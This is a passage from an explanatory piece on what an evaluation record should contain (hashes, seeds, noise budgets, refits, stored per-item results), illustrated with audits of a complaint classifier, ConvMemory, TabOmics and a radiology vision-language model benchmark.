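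| Scoring | Scoring rule, harness, settings, hardware and software versions | A different test passes for a failed repeat |
| Stored results | The result for every item in every run, with an identifier for each | Nobody can find the items that differ or apply another scoring rule |

The record should give a file's hash as well as its name, because the owner of a repository can replace the file and keep the name. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file changes the code. If the auditor has no figure for an entry, they should write "not measured" so that readers don't have to guess.

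For the firm's classifier, the record could look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | complaint-classifier, revision 3.2, 8-bit weights, SHA-256 hash beginning 7c1e04 (full hash in the results file) |
| Meaning of the number | 80.0% (400 of 500) is the score of this one checkpoint. The 95% interval for similar messages is 76.3% to 83.3%. The messages come from 500 different customers. |
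| Fitting steps | 8-bit scales: largest absolute value, 512 training messages. Temperature: lowest log loss, 1,000 held-out messages. Threshold: highest accuracy, 200 other messages. Ten refits of the threshold, each on 200 new messages, gave scores from 78.8% to 80.6%. |
| Seed spread | Five runs with different initial weights and data order scored 80.0%, 78.6%, 81.2%, 79.4% and 77.8%. Standard deviation 1.3 pp. The firm released the first run, as it had decided before scoring. |
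| Noise budget | For a repeat on the same messages: 0.2 pp, the largest change in five reruns on two machines. For the verdict: 3 pp, or 1.64 standard errors. The auditor fixed both rules before the test. |
| Scoring | The model's label must match the auditor's. The script reads every message in full. Script 1.2, PyTorch 2.9.0, batch size 32, one A100 GPU. |
| Stored results | One file with the message number, score, decision and correct label for all 500 messages in every run |

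The verdict is unresolved because the result falls within 3 percentage points of the 78% pass mark, which is inside the guard band. The results from all ten refits of the threshold also fall inside the band, so refitting it would not have resolved the verdict.

The second team's 77.4% differs from the published score by far more than 0.2 pp, so the repeat failed. The team compares its decisions with the stored ones and finds 17 disagreements, all on long messages. The auditor's run was right on 15 of these and the team's on the other two, which accounts for the difference between 400 and 387 correct decisions. Using the scoring line, the team then traces the disagreements to its own script, which cuts long messages short.

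The seed-spread line shows how much the result depends on the training seed. If the firm had released the best of its five models, it would have published 81.2% and a clear pass for the same recipe.

### A released checkpoint without a score of its own

*ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026) describes a system that helps a chatbot find relevant information from earlier conversations. For each question, an older model picks ten candidate memories and the new one reorders them. A question scores 1 if a correct memory comes first, 1/2 if the first correct one comes second, and so on. The average score is 0.6560 for the new system and 0.5824 for the old one.

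The 0.6560 is a mean over five training seeds, and the original run did not save the five models. Pan later trained the downloadable checkpoint with the same recipe and one of the five seeds. Nobody has published a score for it. Pan discloses this and warns users not to expect the checkpoint's score to match the average exactly.

The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.009, so a single run could plausibly score anywhere from 0.638 to 0.674. That spread reflects differences in the data split as well as between models, because in this study the seed also determines which half of the conversations a model trains on and which half it is tested on. Some runs may therefore have had an easier test. A user who runs the released file on the whole benchmark would also probably get too high a score, because half of the conversations were in its training data. Printing the file's score on its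 own held-out half would solve both problems.

Pan reports a second five-seed average for the same design, 0.6677, from models retrained inside another test script. Pan describes the gap of 0.012 as about 1.3 seed standard deviations, but that standard deviation applies to single runs, and the gap is between two averages of five. If the runs are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.009 × √(2/5), or 0.0057, and the gap is about twice that. Either chance or a difference between the two scripts could still explain the gap. Chance is less likely if both scripts used the same five splits of the conversations, because differences in difficulty between the test sets would then cancel out.

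The scores for each seed would help decide between these explanations. Pan lists the file behind each type of claim, which is good practice, but the result files are available only on request.

### Preserving, recording and reporting a fitted state

Developers can easily release a checkpoint without explaining the fitted values inside it. Shen and Li distinguish three things a developer can do with a checkpoint's batch-normalization statistics. *Preserving* them means saving them in the file, so that the model runs as its developer left it. *Recording* them means writing down which images, image processing and averaging rule produced them. *Reporting* means publishing an accuracy along with how much it changes when someone refits the statistics by a named method.

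Both audited releases preserve the statistics but not their history. Recording that history takes little effort, but only the developer can do it, because an outsider can't tell from a stored mean which images produced it. Even without that record, anyone with the checkpoint, the kept data and the training code can report the shift under a refit.

The SalUn checkpoints that Shen and Li had to exclude show how a missing record can prevent an auditor from checking a reported number. In 54 of 55 CIFAR-10 cases, only the accuracy on removed images failed to reproduce. The weights were available and the evaluation code worked, but the number could not be checked because the release does not document which images SalUn's developers counted as removed. Another 35 of the release's 180 CIFAR-100 checkpoints came with no usable result file, so there was no published number to compare with.

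Research papers are not much better. Shen and Li searched 52 unlearning papers whose text they had, and 42 met an inclusion rule they had fixed in advance. Of these, 19 compared batch-normalized image classifiers with a retrained reference. Only four of the 19 mention the normalization statistics, and one of the four is the *PURGE* paper, which is partly about them. The 52 papers are not a random sample, and some researchers may have handled the statistics sensibly without saying so, but a reader who wants to repeat their work still has to guess how they did it.

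Shen and Li propose adding a line beside each published accuracy. In it, they would state that the accuracy uses the statistics as shipped, name the data and the training script's image processing for a refit, and give the shift in percentage points (pp). The shift in their sample line is +2.47 pp, which matches the average for the bad-teaching method. Because the shift varies so much between checkpoints, a line describing one checkpoint would be more useful: "Refit on 8,000 kept images with the training script's processing, ten times: forget accuracy rises by 3.83 pp, with a spread of 0.06 pp."

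### Should everyone use the same refit?

Shen and Li decline to recommend one refit for all releases. A different refit from theirs might suit a customer who prepares the model for other hardware.

The argument for a standard is that developers who only have to name their convention can still choose whichever one is convenient. If one release refits on 4,000 randomly cropped images and another on 16,000 centrally cropped ones, a reader can't compare their shifts without redoing at least one of the measurements. Benchmark organizers have the same problem with harnesses, and ARC Prize deals with it by running every company's model on one standard harness.

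But a standard can also spread a mistake. If a standards body had adopted Shen and Li's first refit, which used centrally cropped images, the shift published for every release trained on random crops would have been distorted. A rule such as "use the processing from training" avoids this, but publishers would then follow the same instruction while processing images differently for each release.

It seems best to standardize what a release has to disclose and leave the choice of refit open, except that anyone who ranks two checkpoints should refit both the same way. Developers should also choose the refit before they see the shift, for the same reason auditors should fix a noise budget before they see the gap.

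### Repeating the test without repeating the training

A developer can make an evaluation reproducible even when nobody can recreate the model. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, released two small models that predict labels such as tumour subtype from tables with thousands of molecular measurements per patient. They published the settings and seeds for every stage of training, but someone who reruns those stages will not get the same weights.

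López-García and colleagues did not set up the GPU runs to give bit-for-bit identical results. The models learned from artificial tables that a program generated during training, and for most of that training the team had not yet fixed Python's hash seed. By default, Python changes how it hashes text each time it starts, which can change the order in which a program handles some of its data. The recorded training seeds are therefore not enough to generate the same tables again.

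López-García and colleagues released the exact checkpoints they tested, identified by revision and SHA-256 hash, along with the software environment, settings, logs and results for every fold (one division of a dataset into training and test rows). A second team can therefore run the evaluation and compare its results fold by fold.

Results at that level of detail also show small scoring choices. The main score is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. In five of the 505 folds, one class had no test rows, so AUROC was undefined and López-García and colleagues left those folds out of the average. A second team that entered 0.5 for them would get a slightly different average, and readers could use the stored results to trace the difference to those five folds.

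Software versions can affect results even when the settings stay the same. The models use a PyTorch function that picks one of several implementations depending on the hardware, the number format and the shape of the data, and its choice may change between PyTorch versions. Here the number format hardly mattered, with an average AUROC of 0.9406 in a mixed 16-bit format and 0.9407 in 32-bit, but an auditor can't know that without trying both. In Shen and Li's quantization study, changing only the batch size made the software use a different routine, which flipped the model's answer for one image.

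López-García and colleagues also changed a setting after training and reported the effect. During training, their code capped each input at 100 standard deviations from its average. A first benchmark run of the earlier model showed trouble with extreme values, so they lowered the cap to 10 for predictions. They worked out the change on datasets outside the reported results, then reran the benchmarks. With the cap at 100, the newer model's average AUROC is 0.9405, almost the same as with 10. Reporting that figure removes most of the worry a reader might reasonably have about a setting changed in response to benchmark results.

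Each released model comes from a single chain of training stages, so the scores describe two checkpoints. The newer checkpoint scored higher on 31 of 46 tasks, but without more seeds this doesn't show that its longer training is a better recipe.

### When the record describes a test that did not run

A complete and consistent record can still be wrong. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (July 2026) audited his own pilot study, which had compared two prompts for writing reports on chest X-rays. With 30 X-rays and five model families, the study called for 300 reports. He could reproduce the corrected results table but withdrew the claims about performance and prompts that rested on it.

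The files for Anthropic's Claude models were labelled A and B, after the two prompts, but all 60 reports came from a third prompt. The program that wrote the reports copied a default prompt into memory when it started, so the script's later change to the original variable had no effect. File names, progress messages and column headings still showed A and B. Comparing those columns measures how much Claude's reports vary under one prompt, not how they differ between A and B. Kozłowski inferred the mistake from the code because nobody had kept the requests.

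Other mistakes affected the images and the count of reports. Four X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed. The 30 X-rays came from 28 patients, not 30. Two reports were empty files that the log had marked as successful, and a third was missing, so the correct total was 297.

The statistical analysis paired results by their position in a list instead of by an identifier. If one model has results for items 1, 2 and 3 but another is missing item 2, deleting the gap pairs the first model's item 2 with the second model's item 3. Kozłowski matched the results again by case and finding, which left 369 complete sets out of 420. A test statistic for differences among the ten combinations of model and prompt rose from 154.73 to 182.29, and the number of significant pairs rose from 26 to 27 out of 45. The stored results made this repair possible, but the reports that Claude never wrote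 under prompts A and B were still missing.

The apparent effect of the prompts also depended on the scoring rule. Another language model had converted each report into labels for 14 findings, and nobody had checked those labels against human readers. One of the 14 was "No Finding", which means roughly the opposite of the other 13. Leaving it out reversed the apparent effect for one family of models, and counting "uncertain" as positive reversed it for another.

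Existing guidance already covers many of the template's entries. According to Kozłowski, the 2024 update of a checklist for AI in medical imaging includes data selection, preprocessing, missing data, software and statistical analysis. Guidance on language models in radiology adds exact prompts, sampling settings and model versions. He objects that a researcher can fill in all of these honestly and still describe a prompt that the software never sent. The entries should therefore come from the run. A script can save and hash the text of each request as the program sends it, and stop if two prompts that should differ have the same hash.

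When a model runs on a company's servers and the auditor can't hash its weights, the checkpoint line should instead record the model name in the request, the name the server returns, the time and the request number. A name such as "latest" can refer to a different model next month. If the server doesn't return a fixed version, the auditor should limit the claim to how the service behaved on the dates of the audit.

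Kozłowski's way of sorting old claims is useful to anyone who inherits an incomplete record. He kept claims that the surviving files establish directly. If a calculation held only for the archived labels, he restricted the claim to those labels. He treated a claim as unverifiable when the evidence for it was missing, and withdrew it when the evidence showed that the test had not measured what the claim described. For example, a missing model version makes a claim harder to check, but it isn't evidence that the wrong model ran. A claim to have compared two prompts should be withdrawn if the prompts turn out to be identical under different labels, because the comparison never took place.

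His account is also limited because he designed the original study, audited it and judged the claims himself, and nobody else has repeated the work. He proposes a set of automatic checks and has written 36 tests for parts of it, but he has only described the checks for model versions and labelling. No other project has tried the checks.

### What the record costs

The auditor already has the information for most of the template and only needs to save it, but refits and training runs take extra compute. At the speed that Shen and Li measured, ten refits take about 37 minutes for one checkpoint and about 138 hours for all 221. These checkpoints are small image classifiers, and larger models would take longer. Refitting a decision threshold takes less compute, because the auditor can use stored scores without running the model.

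Measuring seed spread takes far more compute than refitting. Training the newer TabOmics model took 2.4 days on an A100, so five runs would take 12 days, and that model is very small by current standards. A refit can't replace those runs, because it shows how much a number depends on one fitting step, not how much it would change after retraining. So it seems reasonable to expect a refit from almost every release that has such a step, and to accept "not measured" for seed spread from developers who don't have the resources to train again.

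Confidentiality is harder to deal with than compute. If an auditor publishes every test question, developers can easily train on them, deliberately or by accident. The auditor can publish question numbers and results, and show the questions only to people who agree to keep them private. Kozłowski could not publish his X-rays or the results for each patient because access to the hospital data is restricted. He released totals, code and tests on artificial data, and reserved the individual results for reviewers with permission to see the original data, so outsiders can check his method but can't recompute his 27 significant pairs.

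Others can repeat an unlearning audit's measurement of forget accuracy only if someone keeps the removed examples, or at least a list of them. If a person asked for those examples to be deleted, keeping them for the audit may defeat the purpose of the request. Audits that use public image collections such as CIFAR avoid this problem, but audits of real deletion requests would not. For those, the auditor might have to keep only the result for each example, under a random number, and accept that nobody can run the test again.

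Length is the weakest objection to the record, since the firm's takes up half a page and the details can go in a separate file. With two copies, though, someone may correct one and forget the other. Kozłowski corrected his manuscript, but the public archive still had the old model names, tables and figures. He recommends generating the text, tables and archive from a single file of results. In his own release, the figures are already generated this way, but some of the numbers in the text still have to be updated by hand.
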